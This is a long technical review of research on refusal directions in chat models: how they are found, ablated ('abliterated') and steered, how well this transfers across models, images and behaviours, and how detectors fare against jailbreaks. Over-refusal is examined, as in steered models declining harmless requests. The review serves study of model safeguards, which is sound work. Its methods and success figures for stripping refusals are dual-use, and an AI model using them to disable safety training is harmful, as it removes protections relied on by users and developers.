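# How well refusal-direction methods generalise across models, modalities and behaviours

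## What a refusal direction is, and what generalising would mean

A refusal direction is a direction in a chat model's internal activations that largely controls whether the model declines a request. Removing it makes the model answer many requests it would otherwise decline, while adding it makes the model decline ordinary requests. Researchers can also use it to help tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, because activations on harmful prompts tend to point further along it.

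The first results covered text-only chat models and one behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests. Researchers have since tried the same methods on newer models, other architectures, models that take images and video, and refusals unrelated to harm. When people say the findings "generalise", they can mean at least five different claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

### Inside a chat model

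A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word is usually one token, a rare word several. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most chat models, part of each layer (attention) moves information between tokens, and another part processes each token's vector by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. With h for the vector that enters layer l and F for what the layer computes:

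h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Each activation is a long list of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, the list has 1,600 entries. One can picture such an activation as a point in a space with 1,600 dimensions, and a direction as an arrow in that space.

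A model trained only on ordinary text does not refuse requests consistently, so developers add this behaviour through fine-tuning. For Llama 2, according to Meta's paper, annotators wrote prompts that they thought would draw out unsafe behaviour, compared several responses to each and picked the safest, and Meta trained a reward model on those choices. Such training can make a model decline harmless requests as well, which is called over-refusal. It can also leave the model vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it was trained to refuse. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, tested two jailbreaks on the chat model Vicuna-13B. The model refused 99% of harmful instructions without a jailbreak, 65% when the prompt told it to begin with words of agreement, and 16% when the prompt ended in a string of apparent nonsense that a search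 algorithm had found.

### Three operations

To locate a refusal direction, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. They record the activation at one layer and one token position, usually at the end of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer. Then they average each set and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

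This is the difference in means. Any two prompts differ in topic, length and phrasing, but averaging over many prompts cancels most of these differences and leaves those that systematically separate the two sets. These need not be harm or refusal. If the harmful prompts all happened to be short, r would also reflect shortness. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, guarded against this by testing for harm on prompts matched for sentence structure and wording, where a classifier that saw only surface features did barely better than chance.

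The subtraction gives one candidate direction for each layer. Researchers test the candidates on held-out prompts and choose the refusal direction based on the effect each one has.

The next operation changes the activation. Dividing r by its own length gives a vector of length one, written r̂. The dot product r̂·x (multiply matching entries, then add up) measures how far an activation x points along it. Subtracting exactly that much removes the direction:

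x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂

Directional ablation removes the component of a model's activations that lies along the refusal direction. Researchers usually apply it throughout the network, since a later layer could otherwise add the component back. Making the change permanent by editing the model's weights is commonly called abliteration. The opposite intervention is steering, which adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs: x′ = x + αr, where x is the activation, r is the direction and α sets the strength.

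Reading a refusal direction changes nothing in the model. It only computes the dot product r̂·x, called the projection score, and a detector flags any prompt whose score exceeds a threshold. To evaluate a detector without choosing a threshold, researchers often report its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC is 1.0 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

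Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation, and its activations average (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). If a new prompt produces the activation (5, 2), its projection score is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4, so a detector with its threshold halfway between them, at 3.9, would flag the prompt. Ablation subtracts 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68) and leaves (2.24, −1.68), which scores 0. It does not change the component perpendicular to r̂, which is 2.8 along (0.8, −0.6) both before and after. A model might therefore lose its refusals and keep most of its other abilities, provided those abilities do not depend on the component that was removed.

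Ablation sets the score to zero, but harmless prompts in the example average 1.4, so ablation pushes the activation past them. Adding r to the harmless average gives the harmful average, with a score of 6.4, but adding it to (5, 2) gives (8, 6), which scores 9.6, well above a typical harmful prompt. Plain addition ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so adding the same vector has different effects in different contexts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this among the method's major limitations. One remedy is to set the score to a chosen value instead of raising it by a fixed amount.

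Zou and colleagues distinguish several grades of evidence. A score that separates harmful from harmless prompts shows only a correlation. If refusals appear when researchers add the direction, it has a causal effect. If refusals disappear when they remove it, the direction was necessary for refusal, at least for those prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan trained a classifier to detect harm and found that, within a single model, the direction it relied on detected harm well but did not control refusal when amplified, whereas the plain difference in means did.

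### From steering vectors to a refusal direction

Researchers used vector arithmetic to manipulate meaning before chat models existed. Word2vec, a 2013 method for turning words into vectors, could solve analogies by adding and subtracting those vectors, and researchers working on image generators later found a direction that added smiles to faces. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) cite both as precursors to their technique in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference while the model continued a different text. This led the model to continue "I hate you because" affectionately.

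A vector computed from one pair of prompts is easy to compute but noisy. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, and refusal was one of the seven behaviours they steered in Llama 2 Chat. Panickssery had already built a "refusal vector" for the 7-billion-parameter version that summer, in *Red teaming language models via activation engineering*. That post contains rough versions of two of the three operations. Panickssery subtracted the vector to see what the model would then say, and took the vector's dot product with the activation at each token of an answer. The dot product was positive for phrases such as "I apologize".

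In October 2023 Zou and colleagues combined the two uses, calling them "reading" and "control". Their list of control operations already included the ablation formula. They also extracted a direction from harmful and harmless instructions, but interpreted it as a concept of harmfulness. They reported the effect of strengthening it, but not whether removing it would stop refusals. The same month, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) applied a difference-in-means method to true and false statements and found that it identified truth directions better than other linear techniques.

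Most of the necessary techniques existed by the winter of 2023–24, when Andy Arditi and colleagues were looking for the refusal circuit, meaning the particular attention heads and neurons responsible for refusal. They found its rough outlines but learned little from them. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 post that previewed their paper of that June, describes how they then moved to a higher level of analysis. They thought many kinds of harmful prompt might all lead to refusal through one intermediate feature. If so, erasing the feature should block refusals and injecting it should cause them. They used difference in means to find candidates for the feature, then tested the two predictions with ablation and addition. The paper repeated the exercise on 13 open chat models.

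The post also shows how much results depend on the way refusals are measured. Researchers count refusals with a judge, an automatic classifier that labels each response. The simplest kind checks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but a response without those phrases may still be unhelpful. Arditi and colleagues therefore scored every response twice, once with a phrase list and once with Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies content as safe or unsafe.

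They wrote that they used the name "refusal direction" for convenience, and that the direction might equally represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could interpret. They were also unsure whether the result would hold for later models, which would be larger and might be fine-tuned differently.

### Five things "it generalises" can mean

That last doubt concerns new models, but the word covers more than that. Someone who says that refusal directions generalise may mean any of the following:

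- The procedure works again on a new model. Researchers repeat every step from scratch and obtain a new direction that does the same job there.
- The same vector works in another model, without anyone locating it afresh.
- A vector found on text works on images in the same model.
- The procedure works for another behaviour, such as declining a question that lacks the information needed to answer it.
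- A detector set on one kind of attack catches others.

Procedure generalisation means repeating the method on a new model or for a new behaviour, while vector transfer means reusing the vector itself. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes a similar distinction for mechanisms in general. The weakest claim that two models share a mechanism is that something in each performs the same function, wherever it sits. Stronger claims add that the two sit at similar depths, emerge at similar points in training, interact with other components in similar ways or share a geometry. Successfully repeating the method on a new model establishes that the function is the same, but provides little evidence for the stronger claims.

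The procedure can work on a new model even when the old vector does not, as the two-number model shows. Suppose a second model stores the same information rotated by 90 degrees, so that every (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Harmful prompts now average (−5, 4) and harmless ones (−1, 1). The procedure still works and yields r̂ = (−0.8, 0.6), but the first model's vector no longer separates the two averages, which both score 0.2 on it. The models differ only by the rotation, so anyone who knows it can apply it to the first model's vector to get the second's.

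Real models also often differ in the length of their activations, and then one model's vector cannot be added to another's activation. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) from the activations of Gemma-2B to those of the larger Gemma-9B. After mapping, a vector that steered the small model towards talk of dogs did the same in the large one. Vector transfer of this kind requires data from both models. Bosco and Srinivasan also object that a flexible enough map could build the second model's own refusal direction from any input. They therefore used only a rotation, and a refusal direction from a transformer still had an effect in Falcon-Mamba, a model that passes information between tokens by a recurrent update instead of attention. However, copying the layer and strength settings from one model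 to another failed, and the place in the network where researchers must read the direction also varied with the architecture.

Images raise a different difficulty. A vision-language model typically has an encoder that processes the image, a projection module that converts the result into vectors of the right size, and an ordinary language model that takes in those vectors alongside the text. Since text and images end up in the same language model, a direction found on text can also be applied to image inputs. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, steered three such models with text-derived directions, and at most layers unsafe images drew more refusals than safe ones. But the directions separated safe from unsafe images poorly because both scored high, and for the same reason steering caused over-refusal on safe images. The mere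 presence of an image was moving activations along the direction. In the two-number model, if every image added (3, 4), a harmless image would average 6.4, the same as a harmful text. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this shift from randomly coloured images and subtracted it, after which the safe and unsafe images separated much better.

The procedure for finding a refusal direction can work on other behaviours even when a vector found for one behaviour does not fully carry over. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on 11 sets of prompts. Some prompts asked for harmful content, while others were incomplete, asked for things the model cannot do, or treated it as a human being. Each set gave a direction, and adding any of them raised the refusal rate. But when they ablated the direction for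 safety refusals, the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. A researcher who tested only harmful prompts would have missed this residual refusal and might have concluded that one direction controlled every refusal.

A detector can still recognise harmful instructions when jailbreaks have stopped the model from reliably refusing them. Zou and colleagues built a direction for harmfulness, which may be a separate signal from refusal, using instructions that contained no jailbreaks. It still distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy under the same two jailbreaks that had cut Vicuna's refusals to 65% and 16%. But those jailbreaks were written to fool the model, not a detector. Bosco and Srinivasan ran a harder test by optimising prompts against the detector itself. It still flagged all 100 attacked prompts in Falcon-Mamba,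 but the same attack made it less effective in a transformer. A claim that a detector generalises therefore needs to specify the attack, the model, and whether the attack targeted the detector.

### Who can run these experiments

All three operations need access to the model's internals. Locating a direction and computing a score require reading activations, while ablation and steering require changing them during computation. An ordinary API only accepts and returns text, so it allows neither. A commenter on Panickssery's 2023 post noted with some relief that nobody could jailbreak GPT-4 this way without being able to modify its activations.

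Evaluators call the fuller arrangement white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) defines it to include activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. According to the same paper, developers hesitate to grant it because someone who sees activations and gradients has a better chance of reverse-engineering the model, perhaps down to its weights. Evaluators can reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside parties often get only an API, at the developer's discretion, and that access to internals is "currently highly limited".

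Outside researchers therefore test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index of capabilities. But the experiments described above mostly used models with between 2 and 13 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the best open-weight models, so the gap between them and the strongest closed models is much greater than four months. The models tested are also unlikely to be representative. Trott finds no clear principles for drawing a representative sample of language models, but a collection of small models that their developers chose to release probably isn't one.

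## The same procedure repeated on many chat models

The most direct way to test whether the procedure generalises is to repeat it on a new model and see whether removing the direction found there stops refusals. By late 2026 researchers had done this on dozens of open-weight models, from half a billion parameters to about a trillion. The procedure usually reduces refusals, but the size of the reduction varies enormously. Much of this variation comes from how researchers look for the direction and how they count refusals, so it is hard to tell how much comes from differences between the models.

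### Thirteen models in 2024

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at every layer and at several token positions after the user's request. In a large model, this produces a few hundred candidate directions.

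They then screened the candidates on separate prompts. A good candidate had to suppress refusals when removed and cause them when added, and removing it also had to leave the model's behaviour on harmless requests almost unchanged. To check this they used the KL divergence, which compares two sets of next-token probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

Here P comes from the original model and Q from the altered one. The divergence is zero if the two are identical. If the original model began its answer with "Sure" 90% of the time and with one other word 10% of the time, and the altered model used each word half the time, the divergence would be about 0.37.

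The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. In all 13 models, ablating the direction lowered both the refusal score, based on the phrase list, and the safety score, based on Llama Guard 2. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined and said that listing them could be harmful.

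Removing a direction might also damage a model's general abilities, so Arditi and colleagues ran standard capability tests on the largest model in each family. On three tests, covering general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, no score moved by more than 1.5 percentage points. But all five models scored 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt people into repeating common falsehoods. They point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

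The results varied more on HarmBench, a benchmark for attacks on safety training. Its rules require each model's default system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. Arditi and colleagues ran the edited models with and without this prompt and measured how often the models produced the harmful content requested.

| Edited model | Success with default system prompt | Success without it |
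|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Each row describes one edited model with one refusal direction removed, so only the system prompt can explain the gap between the columns. Llama 2's default prompt includes an explicit instruction to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only instructs the model to be a helpful assistant. An edited Llama 2 may still follow a written instruction to decline, like any other instruction. If so, ablation removed the refusal behaviour learned in training but left the model able to refuse when instructed to. Either way, someone who had tested Llama 2 70B only with its system prompt would have concluded that the method barely works on it.

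In the paper, Arditi and colleagues extended their earlier doubt about larger models to the leading proprietary ones. They also thought their method of finding the direction was probably not the best available, and called the paper an "existence proof". That term fits the screening, since a single candidate out of several hundred that works on fresh prompts shows that the model has a working direction. If none works, the model may still have one that the screening missed.

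### More models, and weaker effects

Later comparisons cover more models. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four publicly available tools on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model worked with at least one tool, but Young reports refusal rates for only eight models. These exclude Falcon-Mamba, the only state-space model tested, so the paper shows that the software ran on Falcon-Mamba but not whether refusals fell.

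After the edit, the eight models still refused between 2 (Zephyr-7B) and 54 (StableLM-2-12B) of 100 harmful prompts. Young's table doesn't give refusals before the edit, so these counts alone don't show how well each model's refusals withstood it. Zephyr may have had few refusals to lose, because its developers trained it without explicit attention to safety.

The judge is a bigger problem because Young's word list included "illegal" and "unethical", so a model that complied after a disclaimer still counted as refusing. Young compared the word list with a trained classifier on 900 responses from six edited models to a different set of harmful prompts. The word list classed 72% of the responses as non-refusals, while the classifier classed 96% that way. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 50% and 100%. That model had looked like one of the most resistant in the main test, with 42 refusals out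 of 100, but many of those may have been answers with a warning attached. Young does not treat the classifier as ground truth, since it also makes mistakes.

Still, the judge probably does not explain everything. Across the eight models, those with more remaining refusals also tended to have larger KL divergences on harmless prompts (correlation 0.87), meaning that the edit changed their ordinary behaviour more. One would expect this pattern if the search had chosen a poor direction. An edit that was only too weak would have left both refusals and ordinary behaviour largely intact.

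Young's capability results are also less reassuring than those from 2024, and they suggest that the harm to a model depends partly on how it is edited. Yi-1.5-9B originally scored 70.9% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. It scored 52.1% after editing with one tool and 72.4% after editing with another. These are single runs, but the 20-point gap between the tools is far outside the benchmark's margin of error.

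The largest comparison is in *Not All Refusals Are Equal* by Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), who edited 24 open models from ten developers. The models range from 0.6 billion parameters to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Model size did not predict how much refusals fell. They fell by 38.9 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but by only 1.4 in Qwen3-14B, which is from the same family and less than twice as large. They fell by 22.8 points in Kimi K2 and not at all in the 123-billion-parameter Mistral-Large.

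These numbers measure something slightly different from the earlier ones. Hadetskyi and colleagues, who work for the security company Cracken AI, wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking but still refuse other harmful requests. They therefore contrasted harmful prompts that asked for a cyberattack with harmless prompts that covered the same topics for education or defence. Subtracting one set's average activation from the other's cancels the shared topic and leaves something narrower than a general refusal direction. They also edited at most 30% of each model's layers, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed the direction throughout the network. "Resistant" in this study therefore means resistant to that particular edit. Hadetskyi and colleagues note that other tools can remove Mistral-Large's refusals, although across all topics at once.

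On Kimi K2, the narrow edit worked roughly as intended. On the researchers' own test prompts, refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7%, while the model still refused every request for explicit content. On prompts from public benchmarks, refusals fell only from 88% to 51%. The researchers noticed that edited models complied less readily as requests became less similar to those used to find the direction. A direction can therefore generalise poorly from one set of harmful prompts to another, even within one model.

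What explains the differences between models? Hadetskyi and colleagues name the type of safety training as the strongest predictor, followed by architecture.

In the paper's inventory, though, training method and developer almost coincide. Only the Qwen models are labelled GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), only Google's are labelled with Google's mixture of methods, and only Mistral's are labelled "undisclosed", so the effect of training can't be separated from everything else a developer does differently. The paper describes GRPO as consistently producing small drops, of 5 to 8 points, yet Qwen3-8B has that label and is among the most susceptible models tested.

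On nine of the models, they also compared two ways of choosing which layers to edit. In the most susceptible models, that choice alone changed the drop in refusals by up to about 70 points, nearly twice the gap between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Models might therefore rank quite differently under another recipe. Newer models are not clearly more resistant as a group. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent releases with their predecessors and answers "not uniformly".

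### Choosing a direction without refusal phrases

The 2024 method screens candidate directions by checking whether the model is likely to begin its answer with a typical refusal token, such as "I". This assumes that the researcher knows how the model refuses. It can also mistake compliance for refusal, because "I can do that" starts with the same token as "I cannot help".

*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) replaced the phrases with a comparison of activations, so its scoring doesn't use the model's answers. It compares activations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A candidate direction scores well if adding it makes activations on harmless prompts resemble those on harmful prompts, and if removing it does the reverse.

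The two-number model from earlier shows that such a score can depend on the form of the edit as well as the direction. Its harmful prompts averaged (4, 5), its harmless prompts (1, 1), and the difference was r = (3, 4). Adding r to the harmless average gives (4, 5), a cosine similarity of 1. But ablating r from the harmful average gives (0.16, −0.12), whose similarity to (1, 1) is 0.14, because ablation sets the projection score to zero and so overshoots the harmless average of 1.4. An affine edit along the same direction sets the projection score to 1.4 and gives (1, 1), a perfect match.

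Siu and colleagues tested COSMIC, their method for selecting a refusal direction, on eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Overall, it performed about as well as the phrase-based method, though sometimes worse. On Gemma-2-27B, the phrase-based method failed to select a direction. COSMIC selected one, but plain ablation produced no harmful answers, while the affine edit produced them for 53% of harmful prompts. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B responded strongly to plain ablation, but were harder to push into refusing harmless requests than that response would suggest, so a method that removes refusals well may not add them equally well.

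Siu and colleagues then tested COSMIC with a system prompt that made models refuse everything. This makes phrase-based screening useless, since every answer is a refusal. When the system prompt affected only the screening prompts, COSMIC still chose directions that worked about as well as before. When it also affected the prompts that supplied the candidates, the success rate of plain ablation fell from 89% to 17% on Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 63% to 84% on Llama-3.1-8B. The method seems to have relied on a contrast between refusing and answering in Qwen, while a contrast between harmful and harmless requests was apparently enough in Llama.

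Models also differ in how they respond to stronger steering. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that in eight models, each steered with its own direction, stronger steering reliably had a larger effect. At the highest strength, adding the direction raised refusal by 0.04 in the least responsive model and by 0.39 in the most responsive, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random directions of the same length raised it by at most 0.02, which is good evidence that the effect does not come from disturbing the activations in general. Siu and colleagues found a less consistent effect in models already modified to refuse less. Adding the direction once reduced the rate of harmful answers by 10 to 20 points, but adding two or three times as much sometimes raised it above the level without steering.

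### Did the model resist, or did the search fail?

Two informal online posts by individual researchers report outright failures. The posts are less well documented than the papers above, but they raise a question that the papers mostly leave unaddressed.

*Refusal Structure Across Models* applies the same basic method to seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. With the best single direction removed, Qwen3-1.7B complied with about 96% of harmful prompts, and both Qwen-1.8B and Gemma 2B with about 90%. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 80%, Phi-3-mini with 39%, Llama-3.2-1B with 21% and Llama-3.2-3B with 15%. The author attributes these differences to some models concentrating refusal in one direction and others spreading it over several.

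The other post, *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace in reasoning models*, reports a 0% success rate on Llama-3.2-3B with one direction, and better results with several. It concludes that removing a single direction no longer works on recent models, especially those above 4 billion parameters. The claim about size does not fit the first write-up, in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama responded far more strongly than the smaller Llamas. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that ablation worked on both a small and a larger model, cutting the refusal score on harmful prompts from 0.85 to 0.04 in Qwen-1.5-0.5B, which is half the size of the smallest Llama, and from 0.98 to 0.00 in Gemma-2-9B.

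Several teams have tested the same two Llama models, so their results can go side by side.

| Source | What it measures | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusal Structure Across Models* | Compliance, best single direction | 80% | 15% |
| *Exploring the multi-dimensional refusal subspace* | Attack success, single direction | – | 0% |
| Young | Prompts not refused after the edit | 76% | – |
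| Siu and colleagues | Harmful answers, plain / affine edit | 62% / 84% | – |
| Hadetskyi and colleagues | Susceptibility class | High | High |

The sources agree that Llama-3.1-8B responds. They appear to contradict each other on Llama-3.2-3B, but the disagreement is partly over how they label results. Hadetskyi and colleagues put Kimi K2 in their "high" class for a drop of 22.8 points, and models with the kind of safety training that Meta used for Llama clustered around a drop of 20 to 25 points. The informal comparison counted 21% compliance as a failure, so one team may call a model highly susceptible when another would call it resistant.

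There is better evidence that the search causes at least some of the failures. In the informal data for Llama-3.1-8B, the best direction gave 80% compliance, and the direction from the layer just before it gave 10%. A slightly coarser search could have missed the best direction, and the model would have been labelled "resistant". Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, intervened only at the last layer of Llama-3.2-3B and raised attack success from 10% to 57% by defining the direction differently. A single direction can therefore have a large effect on that model, even if a search yields a result of 0% or 15%.

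Results also depend on the model. In the seven-model comparison, the same basic method found strong directions in the Qwen models and weak ones in the small Llamas. Something about those Llamas makes a working direction harder to find, even if one exists. Refusal in these models may be spread over several directions. Hadetskyi and colleagues start from a similar idea, citing geometric work on "refusal cones", which are families of directions that affect refusal. But a failed search for one direction is weak evidence for several, because a bad layer or a badly chosen set of prompts would produce the same failure. To establish that refusal depends on several directions, a researcher would have to search hard for a single direction with more than one method, and show that several still do much better on the same prompts with the same judge.

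### How far a run of successes reaches

Success on all 13 models is consistent with a fair number of failures among chat models in general. If the procedure failed on one chat model in five, a random sample of 13 would still contain no failures about 5% of the time (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). The 13 were also not independent. Models in one family share much of their training data and methods, so the five families may be the better unit to count. Even if the procedure failed on 45% of families, it would succeed on all five about 5% of the time. The weak and null results in the later comparisons suggest that this caution was justified, at least for any fixed version of the procedure.

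These repeated experiments suggest that a researcher with access to the internals of a new open-weight chat model has a good chance of finding a direction that changes how often it refuses, though the standard procedure may need adjusting. They are not evidence that the models share a vector, because the researchers computed a new one for each model. Researchers also cannot use these results to predict how an untested model will behave, since Qwen3-8B was such a poor guide to Qwen3-14B. The method worked on Kimi K2, so a trillion parameters do not in themselves prevent it from working, but outsiders cannot run the same test on the strongest closed models.

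## One direction or several, and the effect of training

A successful ablation shows that removing one direction is enough to stop a model from refusing, but other directions may have the same effect, and the model may also represent refusal elsewhere. Researchers have since found other directions that work, though they disagree about what those directions mean. They have also changed how models learn to refuse and measured what happens to the direction. The results are evidence about whether future models will have a direction that is easy to remove.

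### What a successful ablation proves

There is good evidence that ablating the refusal direction reduces refusals. In the models tested in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), ablating it at every layer reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 92–99% to 2–6%, while ablating a random direction did not change the refusal rate.

The same experiments show that ablation reveals little about where refusal happens. Removing the direction at the final layer alone also eliminated refusals, but that layer probably contributes little to recognising a harmful request. Ablation there may just erase a refusal decision already computed in earlier layers.

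Ablation also often fails to remove all refusals. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), steering against a single direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The remaining refusals might come from other directions or from an imperfect search for the direction, as with the small Llama models.

Even a complete success would not show that the direction is unique. In the two-number model, harmful prompts average (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). Suppose the model refuses whenever the two numbers add up to more than 6. The harmful average totals 9, so the model refuses. Ablating the difference in means leaves (0.16, −0.12), which totals 0.04, so the model no longer refuses. But ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, 5), and ablating (0, 1) leaves (4, 0). Both totals are below 6, so each of these perpendicular directions also stops the refusal by itself, and every direction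 between them does too. Adding five units of any of these directions to the harmless average brings the total to at least 7, so they all cause refusals as well, and a researcher who had found one would have no sign that the others existed.

### Refusal cones

Something similar seems to happen in real models. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtraction. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding more of it made refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it made the model answer harmful prompts while barely changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

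Ablating the optimised directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models was about as effective as ablating the difference in means, and it did less damage. Qwen2.5-14B scored 70.8 on TruthfulQA before ablation, 63.3 after ablating the difference in means and 67.9 after ablating the optimised direction. Across seven models, using the optimised directions reduced the drop in TruthfulQA score by about 40% on average. Some of the TruthfulQA damage that Arditi and colleagues reported therefore probably came from the particular direction they removed rather than from the loss of refusal.

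Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of working directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero and at least one above zero

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length one. The λ's cannot be negative, because a negative amount of a refusal direction would work against refusal. In the two-number model, the directions from (1, 0) round to (0, 1) form a two-dimensional cone.

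Researchers found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and they checked each cone by ablating 256 directions drawn from it. As the number of dimensions rose, the worst directions in a cone became much less effective, and within the Qwen2.5 family this happened faster in smaller models. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room for distinct directions, since an activation has 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

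A cone of refusal directions doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. The two-number model has a cone but only one mechanism, a sum with a threshold. Finding two perpendicular directions isn't enough either. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, but ablating either one still weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them.

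They therefore defined a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions r and v pass if ablating either one leaves the activations pointing along the other exactly as much as before, at every layer:

cos(x, v) = cos(x with r ablated, v), and cos(x, r) = cos(x with v ablated, r)

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that approximately passed this test, both against the difference in means and against one another. Each one jailbroke models much more often than a random direction, though each further direction had a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of them together worked better than ablating one, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

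That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In the two-number model, ablating the first number leaves the second unchanged, and ablating both lowers the total further than ablating one, even though both feed the same sum. The gains in Gemma therefore fit a single decision with several inputs as well as they fit several mechanisms. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly warns that, in its own results, a perpendicular leftover direction need not be an independent causal mechanism. Although Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, steering with any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

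Optimisation might also find directions that have an effect when someone intervenes on them but that the model never uses by itself. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by searching for additions to the prompt that weakened one of the independent directions. The additions they found jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction did. Text input alone can therefore change how strongly the direction appears. The researchers optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the difference-in-means direction, and they note that this may have hidden mechanisms that differ more.

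### Other accounts, and which can be true together

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025), Pan and colleagues studied how activations shift during safety fine-tuning. According to Labunets's summary in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), they proposed that one dominant direction controls refusal, while smaller perpendicular directions correspond to distinct safety features that people can interpret. This differs from a cone, in which every direction has to control refusal.

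*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* is about where to set the zero point along a direction. If refusal is an affine function of the activation (linear plus a constant), what matters is how far the projection score is from its usual value on harmless prompts. The affine edit therefore restores that value instead of setting the score to zero:

x′ = x − (r̂·x)r̂ + (r̂·m)r̂, where m is the average activation on harmless prompts

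Yu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, plotted the projection scores of harmless prompts in Llama-3-8B and found that they were not centred near zero. Plain ablation sets the score to zero, which puts the model in an unusual state. Yu and colleagues warn that this may fail to stop refusals and may damage the model's other abilities. This would explain why plain ablation sometimes fails on models that have a working direction, such as Gemma-2-27B in Siu and colleagues' experiments.

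The affine edit isn't always stronger, though. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B in *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), answers had an average harm score of 0.80 with plain ablation and 0.58 with the affine edit, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two edits also used directions taken from slightly different points in the network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constant.

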